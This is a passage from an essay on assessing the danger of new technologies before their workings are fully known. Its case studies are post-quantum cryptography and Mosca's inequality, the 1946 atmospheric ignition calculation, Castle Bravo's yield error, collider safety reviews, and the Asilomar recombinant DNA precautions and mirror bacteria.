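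SIKE, a candidate that NIST kept for further study in July 2022, was broken later that month. It used maps from one elliptic curve to another and had attractively small keys. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, published an attack that recovered the key of the smallest version in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. For the two parties to reach the same key, each had to publish where its secret map sent certain points. Castryck and Decru worked out the map from those points, using a theorem that Ernst Kani had proved in 1997. The idea behind SIKE had been public since 2011. Earlier in 2022, Ward Beullens had broken Rainbow, a finalist for signatures, in a weekend on a laptop.

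Bouchard fears that people who prepare early will rely on a wrong theory of the machine. SIKE's designers understood the machine correctly but were wrong about elliptic curves. No amount of research on quantum computers would have revealed that mistake, though a colleague who remembered Kani's theorem might have. Bouchard is right that a precaution can do harm, because a company that had replaced RSA with SIKE alone would have made its customers' data easier to steal.

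An easy way to avoid this is to combine the post-quantum method with a conventional one, so that an attacker has to break both. Google and Cloudflare did this when they tried SIKE on real web traffic in 2019. NIST compares such hybrids to two padlocks on one door, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA*.

A new quantum algorithm has also raised concerns about the lattice standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The AI company Anthropic, which found the algorithm using unreleased versions of its Claude models, published it in November 2026. It attacks some of the mathematical problems behind the standards. Both standards use lattices with a regular algebraic structure, which makes them more efficient. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical earlier attacks ignored this structure,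 while the new one exploits it.

In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of independent cryptographers concluded that the attack doesn't threaten the standards at present. Even against the smallest versions, it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, which makes it much worse than older attacks that are already impractical. It worried them that security would rise much more slowly than people had thought if the standards were scaled up in a certain way. They expect someone to improve the attack but don't know whether it will ever become practical.

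The panel advised everyone to keep switching to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far less effort. It also recommended hybrids, and systems in which people can quickly replace one method with another. In December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to switch faster.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, wrote a simple test for whether to worry. Some data will become readable too soon if

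years the data must stay secret + years needed to switch > years until the machine exists.

The first term matters because attackers can copy encrypted data today and store it until they can read it. The second term is large because encryption is built into so many products. According to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026), NIST notes that earlier transitions took 10 to 20 years.

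Nobody knows the third term, the number of years until the machine arrives. According to National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue*, Google and some other companies in the industry think 2029 is possible, though many experts expect the machine in the 2030s. Suppose it arrives in 2038, twelve years from 2026, and switching takes ten years.

| Data | Years it must stay secret | Plus ten years to switch | Result if the machine arrives in twelve years |
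|---|---|---|---|
| A login code that expires in a minute | 0 | 10 | Safe |
| A company's plans for new products | 5 | 15 | Plans sent in the last three years before the switch become readable too soon |
| Medical records | 50 | 60 | Every record sent before the switch becomes readable too soon |

The company could solve its problem by switching in seven years rather than ten. Switching sooner would only partly solve the hospital's problem, because attackers may already have copies of its records, but each year saved would protect a year's worth of new ones. If the machine arrives in 2029 instead, even the login codes will be at risk for seven years.

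Only the last term depends on the machine. The first comes from laws and ordinary needs, and the second from how quickly people can replace software and equipment. The sum of these two is useful even to someone who accepts Popper's argument and refuses to predict when the machine will be built. A hospital whose sum is 60 years only has to ask whether it is confident that nobody will build the machine in that time.

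Digital signatures are mostly less urgent, because an attacker can't forge one until the machine exists. The exception is long-lived equipment. Fakti.bg's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption* reports a US National Security Agency warning that the way a device checks its own software may be difficult or impossible to update once the device has left the factory.

By December 2026, Cloudflare reported that post-quantum encryption protected 73 per cent of the human traffic through its network. Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage all support ML-KEM. Signatures lag behind, as Ryan notes, and so do governments. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, found that federal agencies hadn't prepared adequately and in some cases hadn't fully identified their vulnerable systems. Agencies' most sensitive systems must use quantum-resistant methods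 for key agreement by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. NIST will discourage the old public-key methods after 2030, and forbid them after 2035, for everything else that follows its standards.

### Where the defenders needed research on the machine

Without basic research that didn't begin as work on security, nobody would have known that RSA was in danger. Shor credits Paul Benioff, who showed in the early 1980s that a quantum system could do everything an ordinary computer can, and Richard Feynman, who was thinking about how to simulate physics and suggested that a quantum system might do more. David Deutsch gave quantum computers a mathematical definition, and an algorithm by Daniel Simon inspired Shor's own.

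For this part of preparation, the dependence claim holds, including the word "only". No finished machine existed, so engineers couldn't have discovered the danger by testing one.

Quantum states are very fragile, so there was still good reason to doubt that anyone could build such a machine. Theorists answered this doubt in 1995 and 1996 by showing that a group of unreliable physical qubits can act as one reliable "logical" qubit, as long as errors are rare enough (recounted in Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*). So by 1996, twenty years before NIST's call, cryptographers had most of the quantum theory they needed.

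Researchers have since used work on quantum computers to estimate how large one would have to be to break RSA-2048. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, calculated that 20 million physical qubits would be enough. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, reduced the estimate to under one million, mainly by doing some of the arithmetic approximately, packing idle qubits more tightly and using less space to prepare the special states that certain operations need.

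Gidney assumed the same hardware as in 2019, so the whole reduction in machine size came from better methods. But he had mostly found a way to use a smaller machine for longer. The 2019 plan needs about 6.7 million qubit-days, and the 2025 plan needs between 4.5 and 7 million, depending on how much slack you allow.

Two estimates from 2026 are lower still, but they assume different hardware. Cain and colleagues use atoms held in place by lasers. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, use superconducting circuits designed to make one of the two main kinds of error very rare.

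| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Cain and colleagues | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Many of the researchers behind the last two estimates work for companies that develop quantum computers, Oratomic and Alice & Bob. The lowest estimate assumes that a qubit can go about 100 years without the rare kind of error, far longer than anyone has measured. If that time is only an hour, the estimate doubles to about 45,000. According to Cain and colleagues, today's most advanced quantum processors have at most a few hundred physical qubits, although researchers have trapped more than 6,000 atoms without yet computing with them.

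The estimates are the best evidence in this case for the claim that preparation and research on the machine are the same activity. Cryptographers planning the switch and engineers building the machine both want to know how large it must be, and both would do the same calculation. Pappalardo and colleagues use it for both purposes, comparing designs for quantum computers and calling for an immediate switch to new encryption.

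But the two would stop at different points, because the engineer has a reason to remove every unnecessary qubit, while the cryptographer only has to know whether the machine might arrive before the switch is finished. NIST proposed its dates of 2030 and 2035 in a draft of November 2024. Gidney then cut the estimate by a factor of twenty and others went lower, but NIST kept both dates in its final report of October 2026. The White House had set the earlier deadlines for sensitive federal systems that June. Gidney supported the dates in the draft, although he didn't expect a large enough machine by 2030, because he preferred "security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

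### Why this case is easier than most

Cryptographers understand the threat unusually precisely, because the mathematical definition of a quantum computer lets them work out what Shor's algorithm can break before anybody runs it. They also know that encryption in which both sides already share a key does not need the same kind of replacement. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that NIST believes its approved methods of this kind are strong enough if they offer at least 128 bits of security. However, cryptographers don't know every algorithm that someone may invent for a quantum computer, as the attack on structured lattices showed.

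The design of the quantum computer hardly matters to the people building the defence. Of the four levels of description, they know its function and its principle, and they can do without the other two. Engineers disagree about whether to build it from atoms or from superconducting circuits, but Shor's algorithm would run on either, so the same precaution is needed for both. Bouchard's count of theories would be misleading here.

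Organisations also know that they need to replace RSA and elliptic curves. They can list the places where they use them and replace them one by one, though this is tedious and many haven't finished the list.

Nobody can be sure that ML-KEM will remain secure, so post-quantum cryptography does not provide the ensured safety that Fodor asked for. But Shor's algorithm cannot decrypt the messages that people already send with ML-KEM, so early work has at least reduced the risk.

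The defence is also separate from the machine. The makers of a web browser can install ML-KEM without any cooperation from the people who build quantum computers. Steamboat passengers could not protect themselves this way, because the protection had to go into the boiler. If the trustees' machine might do harm through its own behaviour, some of the protection may have to go into the machine as well, and the trustees will then need the cooperation of whoever builds it.

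## Judging a danger in physics before the theory is complete

Physicists have sometimes had to judge a danger with less information than cryptographers, who had an exact mathematical definition of the machine they feared. Before the first nuclear test, physicists had to decide whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They later badly misjudged how powerful a hydrogen bomb would be. Before switching on large particle colliders, they had to decide whether one could destroy the Earth.

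### Setting fire to the air

In 1942, three years before the first nuclear explosion, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear bomb might make hydrogen in the air and sea fuse into helium, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023). Each fusion would release more heat, so the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Physicists also worried about nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American bomb project, thought it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk igniting the atmosphere, as Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts. The physicists could have avoided the danger from the start by not building the bomb, but they had to find out whether the danger was real.

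Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski. In a 1991 interview quoted by the forum user undefined314, Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, recalled that Konopinski had shown it to be "incredibly impossible". Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a 1946 report, LA-602. The first test had taken place a year earlier, so the people who ran it must have relied on earlier versions of the calculation.

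A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated layer of air gains more energy than it loses. The three physicists therefore calculated

safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained from reactions per second.

As long as this ratio stays above 1, the fire goes out. The physicists understood the energy losses well. In very hot air, electrons move fast and give off radiation when nuclei deflect them, and the radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. Bethe had helped work out the theory of this radiation in 1934, with no bomb in mind.

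The gains were harder to estimate, because nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react. So the physicists assumed the worst case, that two nuclei react whenever they touch. This makes each nucleus a target of about 2 barns (a barn is a unit of area in nuclear physics). In earlier experiments that fired neutrons and helium nuclei at nitrogen, the target had never appeared larger than about an eighth of a barn.

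Even on these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The safety factor was lowest, at about 1.6, just above 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than the inside of a fission bomb. Heating enough air to that temperature would require a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres, according to the passage quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The plutonium in the first bomb was about the size of an orange. In a fireball that large, the radiation would also hit electrons on its way out and carry off still more energy.

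The safety margin was only a factor of 1.6, with the whole atmosphere at stake, but the physicists had calculated it by exaggerating the danger wherever they were unsure. They still wanted more work done, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. They also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the air across the world.

Konopinski and his colleagues needed only an upper limit on how reactive nitrogen nuclei could be, not an understanding of how they react. A physicist who wanted to understand nitrogen would have measured its actual reactivity, because a figure deliberately set too high would have been no use. This counts against the claim that preparation and basic research are the same activity. But the calculation depended on basic research, since nobody could have worked out how much energy would be lost as radiation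 without the theory of radiation.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, American scientists tested a new kind of hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT, but the bomb released 15 megatons. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the forecast at 6 to 7 megatons, Brookings' *Castle Bravo* at 5 to 6, and the Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) at 6 at most.

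The mistake was about lithium. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy by fusing deuterium with tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Tritium decays within years and is expensive to store, so the designers let the bomb make its own from lithium. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, which turns into helium and tritium when a neutron hits it:

⁶Li + n → ⁴He + ³H

The rest was lithium-7, which the designers treated as inert. But a fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 as well:

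⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

This gives the same tritium and leaves a neutron over. The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon* calls the result a "tritium bonus".

The scientists had prepared for the test using the wrong yield estimate. According to Warrior Maven's *Those Who Witnessed Castle Bravo Looked Into Armageddon*, they assumed 5 megatons when they positioned the ships, drew the exclusion zone and estimated where the fallout would go. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. One of the crew members died.

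This is the best case so far for the view that preparation fails without knowledge of how the device works. The designers had a theory of the bomb, were among the best physicists in the world, and knew that a mistake could kill people. But they lacked one fact about lithium-7, and most of their precautions depended on it. They didn't need basic research to learn it, though. A designer who had thought of the question could have had someone expose lithium-7 to fast neutrons and measure how much tritium it produced.

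They could also have done without the measurement if they had followed the policy of the 1946 report and assumed the worst. Suppose, crudely, that lithium-7 is as good a fuel as lithium-6. All of the lithium then contributes instead of 40 per cent of it, and the forecast rises to

6 megatons × 100 ÷ 40 = 15 megatons.

The exact match is luck, because much of the energy came from uranium rather than fusion. But a forecast like this would have led to a larger exclusion zone.

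Some precautions didn't require a good forecast. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows only with the cube root of the yield, so an explosion 2.5 times as large as expected reaches about 1.36 times as far. Doubling the safe distance would have covered an eightfold error in the yield. Fallout is harder to allow for because its path depends on the wind. Still, the Americans had temporarily evacuated the people of Rongelap, an atoll east of Bikini, for much smaller tests in 1946, and in 1954 they didn't evacuate them until after the fallout had come down.

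### Collisions that nature has already made

In 1999 the Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared it would destroy the Earth, or more than the Earth. The laboratory's director asked the physicists Jaffe, Busza and two colleagues to assess the risk, and they published their findings in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*.

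The largest imagined disaster was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its state of lowest energy, much as water can stay liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it. If so, a violent enough collision might create a bubble of the lower-energy state, which would grow at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. No theory at the time could firmly exclude this.

Piet Hut and Martin Rees had found a way around the lack of a theory in 1983. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting one another since long before anyone built a collider. If *N* similar collisions have taken place without a disaster, the chance of disaster in any one of them is probably not much more than 1 in *N*. A machine that makes *n* collisions therefore carries a risk of at most about

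*n* ÷ *N*.

Hut and Rees counted the collisions in the part of space and time from which a bubble could already have reached us. Jaffe and colleagues report about 10^47 such collisions between iron nuclei at energies comparable to RHIC's. RHIC would make about 2 × 10^11 collisions, so the risk is at most about 2 × 10^−36. But RHIC uses gold, which is about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so collisions between two gold nuclei are about 10^10 times rarer and the limit rises to 2 × 10^−26. This limit relies on an extrapolation, because nobody had measured the abundance of gold in cosmic rays at such high energies. Even if the limit were a trillion times too low, the risk would be at most about 2 × 10^−14, which is still negligible.

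The same method is weaker against strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary nuclei into more of themselves. The Moon has no atmosphere to protect it, and it has survived about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei in cosmic rays and iron nuclei on its surface. But a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might break up before it did any harm, while one made in a collider could be almost at rest. Jaffe and colleagues admitted that someone could get round the evidence from the Moon by assuming that strangelets form only between gold nuclei and only at rest, but remarked that no limit is possible if people may make physical assumptions as bad as they like. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found further gaps in the evidence, but added that they don't affect the theoretical arguments against strangelets,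 on which Jaffe and colleagues mainly relied.

The panel estimated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be at most 10^−22 of the strength needed to form a black hole, which seemed to rule one out. But other theorists were proposing that space has extra dimensions, which would make gravity much stronger over very short distances. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory later undermined the theoretical assumptions on which Frank Wilczek, one of the panel's four members, had dismissed black holes. By the time CERN was finishing the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, some physicists hoped that it would produce black holes.

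CERN commissioned a new review. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, started by counting. About 5 × 10^−14 cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Multiplying by the Earth's area and age gives

5 × 10^−14 × 5 × 10^18 × 1.4 × 10^17 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^22 collisions.

About 2 × 10^17 collisions would occur in the LHC's two main detectors in total, so the equivalent of the whole experiment has already happened naturally on the Earth roughly 100,000 times. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) gives about twice as many collisions, but that difference doesn't matter when the margin is this wide.

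The count isn't enough by itself, because black holes made by cosmic rays would be moving fast. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) expected any such black hole to evaporate in about 10^−27 seconds, as Stephen Hawking's theory implies, but they assumed for safety that the theory was wrong. A black hole with an electric charge would then slow down and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, both of which have survived. A neutral one would need about 3 million kilometres of rock to slow down, so it would pass straight through, and the Earth's survival isn't evidence that neutral black holes are harmless.

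Giddings and Mangano therefore looked for something denser. A white dwarf is a burnt-out star that packs the mass of the Sun into a ball about the size of the Earth, and it can stop a neutral black hole. Whether the black hole then consumes the star depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its stronger short-range form to its ordinary form. They assumed that the black hole would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the star.

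| Distance at which gravity becomes ordinary | Effect on the Earth | Effect on old white dwarfs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.5 nanometres | None before the Sun dies | They may survive |
| 1.5 to 20 nanometres | None before the Sun dies | Black holes would have eaten them |
| Over 20 nanometres | A black hole might eat it sooner | Black holes would have eaten them |

Only the last row describes a danger to us, and astronomers can reject it because they can still see stars it would have destroyed. Giddings and Mangano named eight suitable white dwarfs, all with magnetic fields too weak to take much energy from many cosmic rays. Even if every cosmic ray were an iron nucleus, the worst case because 56 particles share its energy, such a star would have trapped more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years. In the slowest dangerous case, the longest stage of a black hole's growth takes up to 80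 million years. Some of the eight stars are only about 100 million years old, which leaves little margin, but four are at least a billion years old.

A physicist who wanted to understand black holes would be unlikely to have spent so many pages on what would follow if a theory that almost everyone believed were false. The argument also didn't require anyone to find out how many dimensions space has.

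### Only survivors can look

Hut and Rees treated our existence as evidence that vacuum decay is rare. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that this reasoning is flawed, because nobody can observe that their own planet was destroyed long ago. Even if disasters wiped out a typical neighbourhood of the universe every 10,000 years, the few observers would still find no such disaster in their own past.

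For black holes and strangelets, we can easily correct for this selection bias by looking at places whose destruction would not have killed us. Mercury is intact, and astronomers can see stars more than 10 billion years old. This doesn't work for vacuum decay, because the bubble would travel at the speed of light and reach us as soon as we could see it.

So Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age instead. If vacuum decay destroys any given region once every *τ* years on average, the chance that a region lasts for a time *t* is

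e^(−*t*/*τ*).

The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If *τ* were one billion years, a region would be about 55 times as likely to last 5.1 billion years as to last 9.1 billion, so observers should mostly find themselves on planets that formed much earlier than ours. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this with estimates of when habitable planets formed and concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that *τ* is more than 1.1 billion years. They also used the Brookhaven report's estimate that nature triggers such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as a collider would, which puts the risk from colliders at 10^−12 a year at most.

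Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, replied that the first version of their argument contained a fundamental error. A black hole or an asteroid can destroy a planet only once the planet exists, so we can't infer from the date it formed how often this happens. Tegmark and Bostrom's revised version uses the date only for vacuum decay, which would destroy a region whether or not it had planets yet, and that seems to answer this objection. Kent also objected that on cautious assumptions the factor of 1,000 shrinks to 10, which would raise the limit for colliders to 10^−10 a year. He did not find even 10^−12 reassuring when the loss would include every future generation.

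### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Mangano, who helped to write CERN's review, has spoken of probabilities below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). It is hard to be that sure of anything, including one's own arithmetic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this doubt into a formula. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the safety argument is sound, then

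P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Here P(*X* | *A*) is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, which is the only number a safety report can supply.

Suppose that a report puts the chance at one in a billion, that one such report in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. Then

P(*X*) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3 ≈ 1.001 × 10^−6.

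That is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report's figure had been 10^−40, the result would still be one in a million.

Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones, so assuming one flaw in a thousand is not pessimistic. They divide flaws into those of theory, model and calculation, and count Castle Bravo as a failure of the model because physicists had an adequate theory of nuclear reactions but left one reaction out. One of the strangelet papers needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument would be 0.3 per cent, far higher than the paper's estimated risk of two in a billion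 a year. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the survivor problem in its safety report.

The practical advice is to look for a second, independent argument instead of refining the first. If each of three independent arguments has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for doing something like this with arguments from evaporation, electric charge and white dwarfs, each a fallback if the one before it fails. But they didn't think it was enough. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the argument as a whole has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overly bold to assume this without further argument.

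That may be too severe. A flaw in the argument for safety is not evidence of danger, as the Brookhaven panel said about strangelets. Even if Giddings and Mangano were wrong on every point, the LHC could make a black hole only if space had extra dimensions of the right size. Anyone who gives that less than one chance in a thousand already puts the risk from black holes below 0.15 per cent. Ord and his colleagues could answer that the disaster might come from something nobody has listed. The LHC has been colliding protons since 2009 without destroying the Earth, but if it had, nobody would be alive to report it.

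### A limit on the danger, but no remedy

Vacuum decay closely resembles the danger in Bouchard's thought experiment about the end of the universe. Tegmark and Bostrom didn't know which fundamental theory is correct, but they could still conclude that a catastrophe ending the universe around us is very unlikely to happen more often than about once in a billion years, which makes the risk over the next century less than one in ten million. That partly answers Bouchard's question about how soon the danger would strike, but it doesn't tell us whether the danger exists.

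The limit also doesn't show how to prevent the disaster. Only new physics could reveal a remedy, if there is one, so Bouchard is right on this point. But the limit is useful to someone deciding how to spend 10 billion dollars. With 8 billion people alive, one chance in a billion a year means at most about eight expected deaths a year, leaving aside the people who would have lived later, while malaria kills more than half a million people a year.

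The trustees would have trouble copying either of the physicists' methods. Collisions like those in a collider have occurred in nature for billions of years, but nobody has observed anything like the trustees' machine running on another planet. Assuming the worst would be just as hard, because nobody has yet found an upper limit on the harm that a thinking machine could do. Konopinski and his colleagues could set an upper limit on how fast nitrogen burns because a nucleus has a size.

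## Genetic engineering and mirror bacteria, where safety questions and basic research meet

Physicists could assess the safety of colliders using old measurements, telescope observations and calculations. Biologists often can't assess an organism that nobody has made without new experiments, and the experiment that would tell them how dangerous it is may come close to making it. They faced this problem with genetic engineering in the 1970s and face it again with mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of the ones in ordinary living things.

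### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species into what is called recombinant DNA and put it into bacteria, which copied it every time they divided. They usually used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join DNA that could enter *E. coli* to the DNA of a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria got into people.

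In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria resistance genes that their species didn't already have. The other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause.

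About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. *Trust in Science* quotes one of them, Philippe Kourilsky, who made much the same point as Bouchard when he asked how anybody could find out the truth "without experimenting…without taking a minimum of risk".

The participants decided to let most of the work go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk and that they could change as they learned more. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution. At the lowest, people wore laboratory coats and didn't eat, drink or smoke in the laboratory. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered on the way out, and used only bacteria rigorously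 tested to check that they couldn't spread. Some experiments had to wait, including those with genes for toxins and those with more than 10 litres of bacteria that might make something harmful. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued rules along these lines.

### A bacterium that dies outside the laboratory

Air locks and filters are forms of physical containment. Biological containment means choosing or altering an organism so that it can't live outside the laboratory. Berg and colleagues thought biological containment would do more than anything else to limit the spread of recombinant DNA, but the bacteria they had in mind were still being developed.

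Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama in Birmingham, took on the task of weakening *E. coli*, which proved much harder than people at the conference had expected. His strain, χ1776, couldn't build its cell wall without a substance that the human body doesn't make, so a growing cell should burst there. In early versions, some of the bacteria survived by making a slimy coat, so Curtiss's group had to remove that ability too. Bile, which is present in the intestines, also killed the finished strain. NIH approved it in 1976.

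The NIH standard for such a strain was that no more than one cell in 100 million should keep the added DNA going outside its special laboratory conditions. A millilitre of a dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so for a 10-litre culture the standard would allow

10,000 ml × 10^9 bacteria per ml × 10^−8 = 100,000 survivors.

That helps explain why participants at Asilomar cared so much about the volume of a culture, and why NIH wanted weakened bacteria as well as physical containment.

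Curtiss's work supports the dependence claim better than the fire door does, because making the strain required new microbial genetics. It is also a good example of what Stokes called use-inspired basic research. A geneticist who was merely curious about cell walls might have run some of the same experiments and would have been pleased to discover the slimy coat. But they would have had no reason to remove it, or to keep adding weaknesses until the strain was hard to grow.

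### Testing the feared organism

In their 1975 conference statement, Berg and colleagues wrote that biologists knew little about how long laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. They gave this research high priority, but added that the molecular biologists who join pieces of DNA generally don't do it, so they would need to work with people who study infections and ecology. This is awkward for the claim that preparation and basic research are the same activity, because the scientists doing the basic research on recombinant DNA themselves described the safety experiments as outside their usual work.

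Scientists in Britain had volunteers swallow K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* from which Curtiss had made his own, and it disappeared from their guts within days. In 1977 specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that adding genes to K-12 was very unlikely to make it cause epidemics.

Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe, at NIH, went further and led the sort of experiment that the 1974 letter had asked people to stop. In a high-containment laboratory, their group put DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumours, into weakened bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice didn't catch the virus from the living bacteria. Some of the purified DNA did infect mice when the researchers injected it, but even pure viral DNA was far less infectious than the virus itself. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* that the experiments hadn't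 covered all the risks. Still, the bacteria seemed safer to handle than the virus, at least for this virus.

NIH loosened its rules in stages from January 1979, partly because of a discovery made outside safety research. In 1977 biologists studying a virus that causes colds found that its genes come in pieces, separated by stretches of DNA that an animal cell edits out. Others soon found the same thing in ordinary animal genes, partly by using recombinant DNA. Bacteria can't do this editing, so a bacterium with a random piece of animal DNA usually can't make the animal's protein from it. Experiments on how genes are organised therefore also showed that one of the regulators' fears was exaggerated.

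So the same experiment can serve both activities, but people with only one of the two aims might not have chosen it. Someone who just wanted to understand polyoma would not have fed it to mice inside weakened bacteria, and nobody trying just to protect the public would have looked for gaps in the genes of a cold virus.

### What Asilomar left out

Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, thinks nostalgia distorts how people remember the Asilomar meeting. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), he calls it "incredibly messy and human" and says that technical talk dominated it and nobody discussed the people the technology would affect. According to Campos, the scientists didn't start writing guidelines until the lawyers mentioned liability.

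The organisers had deliberately kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. The Soviet Union, which sent scientists to the conference, was then setting up a secret programme to make weapons with genetic engineering. The public had a say only after the conference. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of the work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months while a panel of residents reviewed it.

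Other critics think the scientists were too careful. James Watson, who shared the Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter and later regretted signing it. Berg defended the conference, arguing that scientists had won the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves. No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA, but we can't infer from this how much good the rules did, because the experiments with K-12 suggest that the danger was smaller than people had feared.

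With only four days to work, the participants at Asilomar prepared well for laboratory accidents, the danger they knew how to think about, but did nothing about deliberate misuse. They foresaw that serious problems might arise once industry, medicine and agriculture used the methods on a large scale, but they left those problems for later.

### Life in the mirror

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Louis Pasteur discovered this in 1848. Living things use left-handed amino acids to build proteins and right-handed sugars in their DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Evolution can't produce one from existing life because all of these molecules would have to be reversed at once, so a mirror bacterium could only come from a laboratory. No laboratory can make one yet, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein,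 2026) estimates that this could become possible in 10 to 30 years.

People liked the idea of mirror organisms at first partly because it seemed safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts how George Church and Ed Regis suggested in their book *Regenesis* that these organisms would neither affect other life nor catch its infections. CFCs had once seemed safe for much the same reason, since they react with almost nothing.

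In February 2019, about 30 biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became one of their favourites. The foundation then made two grants totalling nearly $4 million to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute and attended the meeting, told Ornes that everybody thought the idea was cool and that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room.

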